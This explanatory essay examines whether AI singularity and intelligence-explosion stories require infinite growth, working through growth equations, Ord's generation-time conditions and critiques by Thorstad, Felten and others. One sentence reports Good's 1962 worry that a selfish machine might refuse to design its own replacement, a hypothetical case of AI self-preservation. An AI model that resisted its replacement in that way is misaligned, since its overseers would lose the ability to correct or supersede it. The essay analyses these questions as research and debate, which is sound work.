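# AI singularity stories and whether an intelligence explosion needs unlimited acceleration

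## What do stories about an AI singularity claim?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which machines more intelligent than people advance technology faster than people can follow or control. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave it that name in a 1983 magazine article, though the idea is older. In most versions, the cause is an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems build more capable successors, so capability rises much faster than it did under human research alone.

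The original texts about an AI singularity mostly predict something other than unlimited progress, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the idea's best-known popular author, explicitly denies infinite growth. Readers often misunderstand this because the word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it can mean a point in time at which a quantity passes every finite value. Growth that leads to such a point is called singular growth. Readers who think the stories predict this kind of growth can easily dismiss them, since nothing physical grows without limit.

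### How quantities grow

A quantity grows linearly when it gains the same amount every year, and exponentially when it gains the same percentage every year, as with compound interest. Super-exponential growth eventually overtakes every exponential, however high the exponential's growth rate. The table shows four quantities that all start at 1.

| Year | Linear (adds 1 a year) | Exponential (doubles every year) | Double exponential (one doubling in the first year, then 2, 4, 8, 16) | Hyperbolic (5 divided by the years left until year 5) |
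|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 128 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 32,768 | 5 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 2,147,483,648 | no value |

The double exponential and the hyperbola are both super-exponential, but only the hyperbola is singular. For most of the five years, the hyperbola is the slowest of the four. It only catches up with the linear column after four years, and it overtakes the double exponential less than a tenth of a second before the end of year 5. Growth can therefore be enormous without being infinite, and which kind a process has depends on how strongly the quantity's size raises its growth rate.

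Growth of this kind usually comes from a feedback loop, in which a process's output becomes its input, as when bacteria make more bacteria. The loop in the singularity stories is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps design its own successors, whether humans still do most of the work or none of it. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three such loops, through AI software, chip technology and chip production. The software loop has the shortest delay because developers only have to train a new model. Chip production has the longest because it requires building new factories.

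Loops also meet bottlenecks. A bottleneck is an input or step that limits the whole process however much the others improve. A restaurant that buys faster ovens but keeps its one waiter can serve only as many dinners as the waiter can carry. Growth that runs into a limit follows an S-curve, slow at first, then steep, then flat. Rabbits in a new habitat, for example, multiply exponentially until food and space run short. While they are still multiplying, their numbers are very little help in predicting where the curve will flatten, and the same is true of a technology on the steep part of its curve.

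### A future nobody can predict

The word "singularity" entered the subject through an obituary of John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing, who died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation in which the two men discussed how technology kept advancing faster. It seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam described the conversation in a single sentence, just after a remark that future generations might lose interest in abstract science, and he did not mention thinking machines or a rate of growth there.

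The phrase "essential singularity" has a technical meaning that both men knew. Near an essential singularity, a function has no limit, finite or infinite, and comes arbitrarily close to every value. A curve such as 1/x, which goes to infinity near zero, has a different kind of singularity, called a pole. One reported sentence is not enough to tell whether either man meant the technical term. If they did, the phrase describes human history becoming erratic rather than growing to infinity.

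Fifty years later, people used the word "singularity" in so many ways that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted the uses into three schools in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog (2007). Each school has a modest core claim and a strong one.

- **Accelerating change**, which Yudkowsky associates with Kurzweil: technological change feeds on itself. In the strong form, it follows curves smooth enough to date future inventions.
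- **Event horizon**, Vinge's school: minds better than human ones will make the future far stranger than new gadgets could. In the strong form, nobody can predict anything after they appear.
- **Intelligence explosion**, the school of the statistician I. J. Good and of Yudkowsky himself: smarter minds are better at making smarter minds. In the strong form, the loop races to superintelligence.

Although the core claims support one another, the strong claims conflict. For example, extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to 2099 means predicting a future that Vinge's school calls unpredictable. It also means assuming that the old pace will hold after much faster thinkers have taken over the research.

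The label fits Vinge's own paper, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), written for a NASA symposium. In it he called the event "a point where our models must be discarded" and expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. He also expected much faster progress, with new minds creating still better ones on ever shorter time scales, and at one point called the result an "exponential runaway". But he gave no figure for the speed, and he did not think speed mattered most. He suggested that a dog's mind run at very high speed might still produce no human insight in a thousand years of dog life.

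Loss of predictability requires very little growth. Yudkowsky illustrates the school with the chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves a person could predict only by playing as well as it did. Deep Blue was a fixed machine and did not have to improve to be unpredictable in this way. A system that is well above human ability and has stopped improving could be just as hard for people to predict.

Vinge also described a world in which no singularity happens. In it, engineers fail to automate the growing complexity of chip design, hardware performance levels off in the early 2000s, and people enjoy very powerful machines that never "wake up". He thought this world would look like a golden age and also be an end of progress. So in Vinge's picture, levelling off prevents the singularity only if it happens before machines surpass human intelligence. He left open what happens to hardware performance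 after that.

### Growth rates that rise and stay finite

Kurzweil's account is more quantitative. He proposed a "law of accelerating returns" in a 1999 book and set it out point by point in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001). Under this law, each stage of evolution or technology supplies tools for the next, so progress compounds. Success also attracts money, which raises the growth rate itself. Kurzweil accepted that any single technology follows an S-curve, but he argued that when one technology's curve flattens, another technology takes over, as transistors took over from vacuum tubes and integrated circuits from separate transistors. As evidence, he plotted the computing speed that $1,000 would buy on 49 machines from across the twentieth century. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by the time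 he wrote.

In the model behind the law, computing power per dollar is proportional to the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the computing power in use. With constant spending, this feedback produces exponential growth. If spending also grows exponentially, the equations give a double exponential like the one in the table. (The formula Kurzweil prints for this case is slightly off. Its exponent rises with the square of time, which makes growth faster than exponential but slower than double exponential. The curve he fits to the historical data is a true double exponential.) Extended to 2100, the fitted curve gives roughly 10<sup>58</sup> calculations per second for $1,000. Every value on the curve is finite, even this preposterously large one.

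In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil distinguished his forecast from a mathematical singularity. He explained the mathematical sense with the function y = 1/x, but wrote of his own forecast that "the growth rates will still be finite". He thought change would appear to tear the fabric of history, but only to people who had not merged with their technology. Unlike Vinge, he expected those who had merged with it to keep up.

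Kurzweil is less careful with his imagery than with his equations. He placed the world of 2005 near the "knee of the curve", where an exponential trend supposedly turns explosive, but an exponential curve has no such point. A bend appears towards the right-hand side whether the curve is drawn over ten years or a hundred, because of the scale of the axes. Dating the singularity therefore requires a standard from outside the curve, such as the moment when unaided people can no longer follow events. Later usage is looser still. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, announced that the world was already in the singularity, and described it as part of a single exponential with no decisive tipping point.

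### Machines that design machines

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, made the argument that most later writers defend or attack. He imagined a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good argued that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and human intelligence would fall far behind.

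In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had already defined "explosive" in a note as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". Medicine, for example, might make giant strides every month. In the same essay, Good thought it unlikely that machine intelligence had a ceiling so low that machines would write music gifted humans would find uninspired. This does not imply that there is no higher ceiling. In another note, Good wondered whether a brain above a certain size might become impossible to organise, though he preferred other explanations for the limits of human intelligence.

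Good's reasoning has a gap, which is easiest to see in a restatement by the philosopher David Chalmers. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) derives from Good's premises a sequence of ever more intelligent machines, provided that each machine does what it is capable of. But a sequence can keep rising without ever passing a fixed limit. If machines score 100, 150, 175, 187.5 and so on, with each gain half the last, every machine beats its predecessor but none reaches 200. Yudkowsky's post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute fills the gap with a condition drawn from nuclear fission: each improvement has to trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If each triggers 1.1 more, a single improvement leads to over a hundred in the fiftieth generation. If each triggers 0.9, the chain dies out after a total of ten improvements. Yudkowsky expected the process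 to produce superintelligence and later hit physical limits, much as a bomb releases a finite amount of energy.

In one version of the story, computing speed grows without limit in a finite time. The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described it in 1985, and Yudkowsky gave a condensed version in 1996 that he later marked as obsolete. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of work by the designers, and the designers are AI systems running on the computers they design. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The intervals add up to four years, by which time speed has doubled infinitely many times. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion. He adds that if each new machine were also 10% more intelligent than the last, speed and intelligence would both pass every finite level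 within the four years, and that this process would deserve the name "singularity". But he points out that the laws of physics forbid it, and he defends the weaker claim that speed and intelligence might approach the limits of what is physically possible, which probably lie far above the human brain. Chalmers himself uses "singularity" to mean Good's mechanism, whether or not speed or intelligence grows without limit.

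The most detailed recent story of this type is *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Eli Lifland and two colleagues published in April 2025. They predicted that superhuman AI would have a larger impact over the following decade than the Industrial Revolution had. They measure the feedback loop with a progress multiplier, which is the pace of algorithmic progress with AI help divided by the pace human researchers would manage alone. In the *Takeoff Forecast*, a technical supplement to *AI 2027*, the multiplier is 5 when AI can do the work of the best human coder, in March 2027. It is 25 when AI can do the work of the best human AI researcher, which the scenario dates to August of that year. The median estimate is that humans alone would need 19 years to get from there to a superintelligent AI researcher. At 25 times the speed, it would take about nine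 months.

Those figures are very uncertain. The 80% range around the 19 years is 2.3 to 380 years, so by the same method the wait could be over a decade even at 25 times the speed. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander advised readers to treat the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case, and said that several of the team, including him, had later median forecasts. By the end of 2025 the team had a new model, described in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), that put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one had.

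The scenario claims that growth accelerates to a specific, finite rate. According to Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, AI research at the end of the story runs 2,500 times faster than it would without AI, or about a decade of progress every day or so. AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, has a segment on when "time horizons go infinite". A time horizon is the length of task that an AI system can complete with a given reliability, so an infinite one would mean that no task is too long for the system, not that the system is infinitely intelligent.

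### A version precise enough to test

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) divides the hypothesis into three parts to make it definite enough to argue against: a quantity, a claim that the quantity will grow at an accelerating rate, and a claim that this growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history. The quantity is the general intelligence of self-improving artificial agents. The discontinuity comes when those agents are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human and control what happens to humanity.

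Whether growth counts as accelerating depends on how one measures it. When a quantity grows exponentially, as from 1 to 2 to 4, its absolute gains increase but its percentage growth stays the same. Exponential growth can also be slow. Thorstad notes that at 2% a year, intelligence would need almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and that even if it doubled every two years, it would need twenty. Many advocates therefore use hyperbolic models. In a 2014 model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

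Thorstad thinks such growth claims lack support, chiefly because good ideas become harder to find. But his wording of the hypothesis is useful because it requires less growth than Bostrom's curve shows. Growth has to stay exponential or faster only until machines far surpass people, and some of the advocates he cites set the minimum at a hundred to a thousand times the human level. Bostrom's curve passes the thousandfold mark about three days before it goes to infinity, so the hypothesis would still be true if growth stopped at that mark.

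The weakest part of these stories is the claim about quantity, because general intelligence has no agreed unit. "A thousand times more intelligent" therefore has no settled meaning, and forecasters use substitutes such as the speed of research.

*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) raises a related doubt about what exactly the "self" in self-improvement is. Salvaggio attributes much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding to a training method that rewards models for answers a program can check automatically. He argues that skill at checkable tasks need not carry over to the rest of research. He also argues that many copies of one model lack the variety a productive loop needs, and that if they are left to work on their own output, they eventually produce only noise, like a microphone placed beside its own loudspeaker. He cites an experiment from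 the summer of 2026 in which researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, and had the papers' human authors grade the results. The agents handled the engineering but did not notice when an approach had plainly failed, and so did not start again.

Salvaggio expects defenders to answer that these are only today's models. That answer is weak on its own, because defenders could give it after any failure. A better answer starts with Good's argument, in which one machine designs another, better machine rather than improving itself. In 1962 Good even worried that a selfish machine might refuse to design its own replacement. Forethought also describes improvement in an entire research system, including its models, experiments and chips. Unlike the microphone and the loudspeaker, such a system receives new information from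 outside the loop, because each time a laboratory trains a new model, it learns whether that model performs better than the last one.

This reply preserves the mechanism, but if the whole research system is what improves, then the people in it are part of the loop. The loop runs at human speed wherever they still have to choose the question or recognise that an approach is hopeless. The NeurIPS experiment suggests that the agents of mid-2026 still needed people to recognise a hopeless approach. It did not test the choice of question, since the researchers supplied it.

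## When does growth reach infinity in finite time?

The time each pass around the self-improvement loop takes matters as much as what the pass achieves. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this the generation time, a term borrowed from the study of epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. He shows that a loop made of separate steps can produce singular growth only if its generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough, whereas super-exponential growth does not require this. Most recent mathematical models of an intelligence explosion leave out the generation time, which is one reason their curves go to infinity so easily.

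### When size sets the speed

The usual starting point is the equation

dA/dt = kA<sup>p</sup>

Here A is some measure of AI capability, dA/dt is the speed at which it grows, k is a constant and p is the growth exponent. If p is 0, capability grows linearly. If p is ½, it grows with the square of time. If p is 1, the speed is proportional to the current level, and capability grows exponentially as A = A<sub>0</sub>e<sup>kt</sup>, where A<sub>0</sub> is the starting level.

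For p = 2, let A start at 1 and let k be 1. The equation rearranges to dA/A<sup>2</sup> = dt. Integrating both sides gives 1 − 1/A = t, so

A = 1/(1 − t)

Capability is 2 at time 0.5, 10 at time 0.9 and 1,000 at time 0.999, and the formula is undefined at time 1. The first doubling takes half a unit of time, the second a quarter and the third an eighth, so infinitely many doublings fit into one unit. On the exponential with k = 1, every doubling takes 0.69 units, so capability remains finite at every finite time.

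Growth reaches infinity in finite time for every p above 1, though it can take a long time. The roboticist Hans Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, wrote the exponent as (n + 1)/n and found that, from the same starting point, the curve reaches infinity at time n. That is time 1 for an exponent of 2 and time 100 for an exponent of 1.01. At time 10, the curve with exponent 1.01 has reached about 38,000, while an ordinary exponential has reached about 22,000. Anyone measuring capability with the usual errors would struggle to tell these two curves apart.

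An exponent above 1 can come out of fairly cautious economics. Ord starts from a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones, in which technology improves at the rate

dA/dt = δL<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>1−β</sup>

L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, and β is above 0 because ideas get harder to find. With a fixed staff, the exponent on A is 1 − β, which is below 1, so growth is slower than exponential. But if AI systems do the research, L becomes compute multiplied by A, the efficiency of the AI software. With compute held constant, the exponent on A is then 1 + λ − β. For example, if λ were 0.6 and β were 0.4, the exponent would be 0.6 with a fixed human staff and 1.2 with an AI staff. In this model, growth reaches infinity in finite time whenever λ is larger than β, and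 only data about AI research can settle whether it is.

In this model, A measures how cheaply AI labour runs, not how intelligent it is, so Ord calls the result a labour explosion. He treats it as something like a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

He also doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. Modellers expect the equation to fail at some point before the singularity, but it can still be a good model. If a quantity followed the curve 1/(1 − t) from time 0 to 0.999 and then flattened, the equation would have correctly predicted a thousandfold increase, even though the quantity never became infinite.

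### Adding up the time

The power A<sup>p</sup> is a convenient choice, and nothing guarantees that AI research follows it. Ord replaces it with any function f, so that dA/dt = f(A), and asks how long the climb to infinity takes. At level A, a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times over all levels gives

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A<sub>0</sub> to infinity

If the integral converges to a finite number, capability passes every finite level by time t*. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. f must also stay above zero, because growth stops at any level where f falls to zero. For f(A) = A<sup>2</sup> and a start at 1, the integral is 1, which matches the solution above. For f(A) = A, the integral is the logarithm of A, which has no upper limit, so exponential growth does not reach infinity in finite time.

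Some functions grow faster than A and still fail the condition. The simplest is

dA/dt = A log A

where log is the natural logarithm. To solve it, call the logarithm u. The growth rate of u is then (dA/dt)/A, which is log A, which is u again. So u grows exponentially, and A grows as an exponential of an exponential. Starting from 2, capability is about 7 at time 1, 168 at time 2, 1.1 million at time 3 and more than 10<sup>44</sup> at time 5. Its percentage growth rate rises without limit, so it overtakes every exponential.

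It still has a finite value at every date. The first doubling takes 0.69 units of time, the next 0.41, then 0.29, then 0.22. The doubling times shrink toward zero, but the first n doublings together take log(n + 1), which grows without limit. Shrinking doubling times therefore produce a singularity only if they shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite.

Ord suggests that this equation could arise, for example, if A is the number of AI researchers and each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of that number because they learn a little from one another. He later discovered that Kurzweil had favoured the same equation in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec, partly because it avoids infinity. But the range of such functions is narrow. If the logarithm is raised to the power 1.01, the integral converges. Ord thinks that if only continuous equations mattered, super-exponential growth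 that never becomes singular would be little more than an interesting footnote.

A quantity that reaches infinity in finite time can also stay small until just before it does. The equation dA/dt = e<sup>A</sup>, with A starting at 0, has the solution A = −log(1 − t), which goes to infinity at time 1. A is 4.6 when 99% of that time has passed, and just under 21 when a billionth of it is left.

### Loops with separate steps

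A differential equation assumes that every gain feeds back at once. An AI laboratory has to finish building a model before that model can help to build the next one. If A<sub>n</sub> is capability after n passes around the loop, the natural description is

A<sub>n+1</sub> = A<sub>n</sub> + f(A<sub>n</sub>)

With a fixed generation time, this can never produce a singularity, whatever f is. Only finitely many passes fit in before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so the total is finite. The same holds if the generation time varies but never falls below some positive minimum. Ord finds that a continuous equation in which growth depends on capability a fixed time ago has no singularity either.

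The table applies this to growth at the rate A<sup>2</sup>. In the two right-hand columns, each pass adds A<sup>2</sup> multiplied by the generation time.

| Time | Instant feedback | Generation time 0.1 | Generation time 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.3 | 1 |
| 1 | no value | 6.1 | 2 |
| 1.5 | no value | about 16,250 | 2 |
| 2 | no value | about 6 × 10<sup>103</sup> | 6 |

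A delay of a tenth of a unit removes the singularity but changes little else, since capability still becomes extremely large within another unit of time. A longer delay makes much more difference to anyone living through the process. With a generation time of 1, capability reaches only 6 by time 2, then 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 over the next three generations.

Generation times need not stay fixed, because better AI systems may build their successors sooner. Ord's central theorem covers this case. Let T<sub>n</sub> be the time that the nth pass takes. Capability has a singularity if and only if both of these hold:

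- the generation times T<sub>1</sub> + T<sub>2</sub> + T<sub>3</sub> + … add up to a finite total, and
- capability eventually passes every finite level as the number of passes increases.

He names the first the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes fit infinitely many steps into a finite time, and the second the boundlessness condition. The proof is short. If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many passes happen before any given date, so capability is still finite then. If they add up to a finite total, all the infinitely many passes are over by that time, and the boundlessness condition guarantees that capability has passed every level. Failing either condition rules out infinite capability in finite time, however easily the other is met.

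Generation times that shrink to zero don't always meet the first condition, because their sum can still be infinite. If the nth pass takes 1/n years, the total time, 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, grows without limit. If the nth pass takes 1/n<sup>1.01</sup> years, the total is about 101 years. Ord pairs the first sequence with huge gains, where each pass multiplies A by 2<sup>A</sup>, and the second with tiny gains, where the nth pass adds only 1/n to A. Only the loop with tiny gains reaches infinity in finite time.

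After a million passes, the first loop has been running for 14.4 years and the second for 13.5. Capability in the first is far too large to write in ordinary notation. Capability in the second has risen by 14.4 units in total and will not reach infinity for about another 87 years.

Ord thinks the generation time of a real loop is very unlikely to go to zero. His examples range from decades (replacing the machines that print today's most advanced chips) to months (designing a better way to train a model) to seconds (rewriting the software that surrounds a model and gives it tools). The loops that take seconds improve only a small part of the system, and he expects them to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes. AI may greatly shorten any of these times, but some minimum probably remains. If so, capability can grow super-exponentially for a while without ever being on course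 for a singularity. Ord calls this the default once a growth model includes the generation time.

### Computers that speed up their own designers

The speed explosion, in which AI systems design the computers they run on, meets both conditions. Its doublings take two years, one year, half a year and so on. These times add up to four years, so speed passes every finite level within four years.

That sequence is a later simplification. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) gives the original version, which has two equations. In the first, the research community, which is partly artificial, grows at a rate equal to spending on AI multiplied by the computing power a dollar buys. In the second, computing power per dollar grows by a percentage proportional to the community's size. Combined, the equations make the community's growth rate rise with the square of its size,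 as in the case p = 2.

In these equations, growth reaches infinity at any positive level of spending, and the amount spent only affects when. If one year's spending, at the starting price of computing, buys machines equal to the entire human computer-science community, growth reaches infinity in about four and a half years. With a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth it takes more than 21.

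Solomonoff did not believe growth would become infinite. He wrote that such results usually show where equations stop being valid, and he identified the weak point as the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. For the 11-year case, he predicted a research community at least 100 times larger. Growth need not become infinite for this to happen, but the equations must hold for nearly the whole period, because the community reaches that size only about six weeks before the singularity. If the equations failed a year earlier, the community would be about a tenth of that size.

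*Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) expresses the same idea in two lines of math. Let W be the world's knowledge and V the speed of computers, and suppose that each fixed addition to knowledge multiplies speed by the same factor, so that V = e<sup>W</sup>. While people do the research at a steady pace, W rises steadily and V grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. Once computers do the research, W rises in proportion to V. This change alone raises the growth exponent of computing speed from 1 to 2, and the solution becomes V = 1/(1 − t), which reaches infinity at t = 1.

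Moravec then asked how much faster each generation of machines has to be for growth to reach infinity in finite time, and Ord describes the answer. Suppose the time each generation takes is inversely proportional to the speed of the machines designing it. If the nth generation is n times as fast as the first, the generation times shrink as 1/n and their total is infinite. If it is n<sup>2</sup> times as fast, the total is 1 + ¼ + 1/9 + …, or about 1.64 times the length of the first generation. If the first generation takes two years, growth reaches infinity after about 3.3 years. The exponential improvement in Solomonoff's example is therefore much faster than necessary, since speed has to grow only slightly faster than n log n for the total time to be finite.

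Chips are still a poor candidate for growth that reaches infinity in finite time. Every doubling under Moore's law has needed more researchers and capital than the last, and factories take time to make a new generation of chips, however fast the designers think.

### What rising growth rates do not show

A growth rate can keep rising without capability reaching infinity in finite time. Suppose that an AI company reports capability growth of 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If the rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, capability is 67 times its starting level after ten months. Ord, who treats the growth as continuous, writes the curve as e<sup>0.05t²</sup>, which is finite for every t. In the equation dA/dt = kA<sup>p</sup>, by contrast, if the growth rate rises with capability, capability always reaches infinity in finite time.

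By contrast, a hyperbola with eleven months left to run grows by 10% in the first month, 11% in the second and 12.5% in the third. Its monthly growth rate reaches 20% in the sixth month and 100% in the tenth, and in the eleventh the curve goes to infinity. After ten months the hyperbola stands at 11 times its starting level, a sixth of the multiple the other process has reached, so the singular process looks less alarming even with a month left to run.

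More data of the same kind would be of limited help, because the blow-up condition depends on f at every level up to infinity, and measurements cover only the levels already reached. Suppose f(A) is the square root of A while capability grows from 1 to 1,000. This takes about 61 units of time, and the measured exponent is ½ throughout, which is too low for growth to reach infinity in finite time. If f then switches to A<sup>2</sup>, capability reaches infinity a thousandth of a unit later. If f instead starts as A<sup>2</sup> and later switches to a fixed multiple of A, growth that looked hyperbolic becomes exponential. Such sudden changes are artificial, but they show that the conclusion depends on an assumption about how f continues beyond the data.

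Ord still counts a measured exponent above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 as some evidence against it. He would also look at how the exponent is changing and how far the generation time can fall. He suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

An earlier paper is much more confident about testing. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, use the same integral as Ord, under its older name of the Osgood condition. They show that if capability I always grows at a rate of at least aI<sup>p</sup>, with p above 1, it reaches infinity no later than

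I<sub>0</sub><sup>1−p</sup>/(a(p − 1))

where I<sub>0</sub> is the starting level. With I<sub>0</sub> = 1, a = 1 and p = 2, this gives 1, as before. (They also count as a singularity a curve that becomes infinitely steep at a finite level. The function 1 − √(1 − t) does this at time 1, when its value is only 1.)

One model usefully adds electricity, cooling, memory and data transfer, which limit how much work a data centre can do each second. In this model, progress is at most that rate of work multiplied by a factor that depends on capability. A limited power supply rules out a singularity only if that factor fails the blow-up condition by itself. If each doubling of capability quadrupled the progress made with the same hardware, capping the electricity would only delay the singularity.

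The test they propose for real data can't rule out a singularity. It estimates p from a company's records, as the slope of the logarithm of the growth rate against the logarithm of capability. They say that if the records show no significant evidence that p is above 1 over a sustained period, and the physical limits hold, this "certifies nonsingularity". But a short or noisy record will usually contain no significant evidence of anything, though they do work out how much data a reliable test would need. Even a perfect record stops at today's level of capability, so they have to extend the fitted curve to infinity to evaluate the integral. The test can also wrongly suggest a singularity. When the growth rate is A log A, which never produces a singularity, the slope is 1 + 1/log A, which is above 1 at every level and still 1.14 when A is 1,000.

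The estimate also depends on the scale of measurement. Jafari and colleagues say that rescaling the benchmark losses in any way that preserves their order leaves the slope unchanged, but such a rescaling can change it completely. In Moravec's model, the slope for computing speed V is always 2. The slope for knowledge W, which is the logarithm of V, equals W and stays below 1 for the first 63% of the time to the singularity. During that period, two analysts could apply the test to the same machines and disagree because one measured V and the other measured W.

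### Infinity on one scale, 100% on another

Whether progress counts as super-exponential can also depend entirely on whether a researcher plots a quantity or its logarithm, since the logarithm of an exponentially growing quantity grows linearly. The EA Forum essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* gives an example from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates models' time horizons, measuring each task by how long people take to do it. The essay finds that a model's horizon doubles with roughly every six percentage points it gains on METR's set of tasks, so a steady rise in the score appears as exponential growth in the horizon.

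The time horizon gives odd results if it is taken literally as an amount of capability. At 50% reliability, it rose from 293 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6, so that one update would have added more capability than the entire history of computing up to Opus 4.5.

Whether growth is singular depends less on the scale used to measure it. If a quantity goes to infinity on some date, its logarithm does too, although it grows more slowly. Ord calls two measures similar when neither can grow without limit unless the other does, and he shows that if one of two similar measures has a singularity, so does the other.

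Dissimilar measures of the same system can disagree about whether it reaches infinity. A system that makes one mistake in every 10 tasks is 90% reliable. At one mistake in 100 tasks it is 99% reliable, and at one in 1,000 it is 99.9% reliable. If the average number of tasks between mistakes goes to infinity on a certain date, reliability only reaches 100% on that date, so the infinity doesn't imply that anything impossible has happened. Physicists met the same problem with black holes. Karl Schwarzschild's equations of 1916 contain one infinity at the edge of a black hole and another at its centre, and it took decades to establish that only the one at the edge came from the choice of coordinates.

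METR's time horizon behaves much like the number of tasks between mistakes. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability, at any length, on the kinds of computer task that METR tests. The system might still be poor at learning from experience or at original work, and another system might solve much harder problems with less compute. METR's longest tasks take humans about 16 hours, so METR could not measure an infinite horizon. Such a horizon would also do little to bring about the singularity in Ord's theorem, which requires a loop that gets faster, because the horizon measures how long a system can keep going.

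Jafari and colleagues' standard measure of capability is based on how far a model's error on each benchmark is above the lowest possible error. A model that reached the lowest possible error on every benchmark would have the highest possible score, and that score is finite. Capability on this scale therefore cannot go to infinity, whatever the growth exponent appears to be.

### Felten's case against a literal singularity

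The computer scientist Ed Felten argued against a literal singularity in January 2018, in a series of posts for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. In the first, *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, he says that almost nothing in nature or society grows super-exponentially, and that even super-exponential growth does not have to be singular. The second point is correct, and Ord's equations show how far growth can exceed an exponential without becoming singular. The first point is open to dispute. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied below the post that the growth rate of the human population had itself risen a thousandfold over the long run.

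Felten had argued only that super-exponential growth was rare. In his second post for Princeton CITP, published a day later, he treats it as ruled out and moves on to exponential growth as the obvious alternative. That does not follow, because even a proof that capability cannot become infinite in finite time would leave other kinds of super-exponential growth possible, such as doubly exponential growth.

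Felten then offers a reason to expect much slower growth. Over more than thirty years, the computing power behind chess programs grew exponentially, and their algorithms improved at a similar pace. Yet the programs' Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, rose in a nearly straight line. (A player rated 100 points above an opponent should win 64% of the points.) Felten suggests that designing machines might be like playing chess, so that multiplying a designer's intelligence adds only a fixed amount to its output, which means dI/dt is proportional to log I. Intelligence then grows roughly as t log t, which is barely faster than linear growth.

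Several readers objected to the Elo scale. Felten conceded in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) that anyone can turn Elo into an equally valid rating that has grown exponentially. Ord makes the same point, describing Elo as the logarithm of a more basic measure in which the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds of winning. Felten prefers Elo because the US Chess Federation divides players into classes 200 Elo points wide, but those classes only show how people like to sort chess players. His better point is that perfect play has a finite rating on both scales. One estimate put it at about 3,600 Elo, when the best programs were rated 3,400 to 3,500.

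A larger problem is that the chess record shows how much skill a given amount of computing power produces, but not how much computing power a given amount of skill at designing computers would produce. Felten's equation assumes that each unit of design skill adds a fixed amount of computing power. In Moravec's model of Moore's law, research multiplies computing speed, so each unit adds a fixed percentage. Combining that assumption with Felten's own diminishing returns gives dx/dt = x log x for computing power x, which is doubly exponential growth. Thirty years of chess results are therefore compatible with both near-linear growth and an explosion. Neither reaches infinity in finite time, so Felten's case against a literal singularity holds up. His case against an explosion depends on how much each unit of research improves computers, which the chess record can't show because chess programs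 do not design their own computers.

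## What happened to earlier curves that pointed to infinity?

Human population followed a hyperbola closely for centuries. That hyperbola reaches infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed. World population was above 8 billion by then, and its growth rate had been falling for more than half a century. The curve failed because people began to have fewer children as they grew richer, which changed one link in the feedback loop behind it.

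### The doomsday equation

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, published the prediction in *Science* in November 1960. They collected 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ and fitted a curve to them. With N for population and t for the date in years, the best fit was

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)<sup>0.99</sup>

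The exponent is so close to 1 that population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left. In 1960, with 67 years left, the formula gives 2.8 billion. With ten years left it gives 18 billion, and with one year left 179 billion. The formula typically differed from the historical estimates by about 7%.

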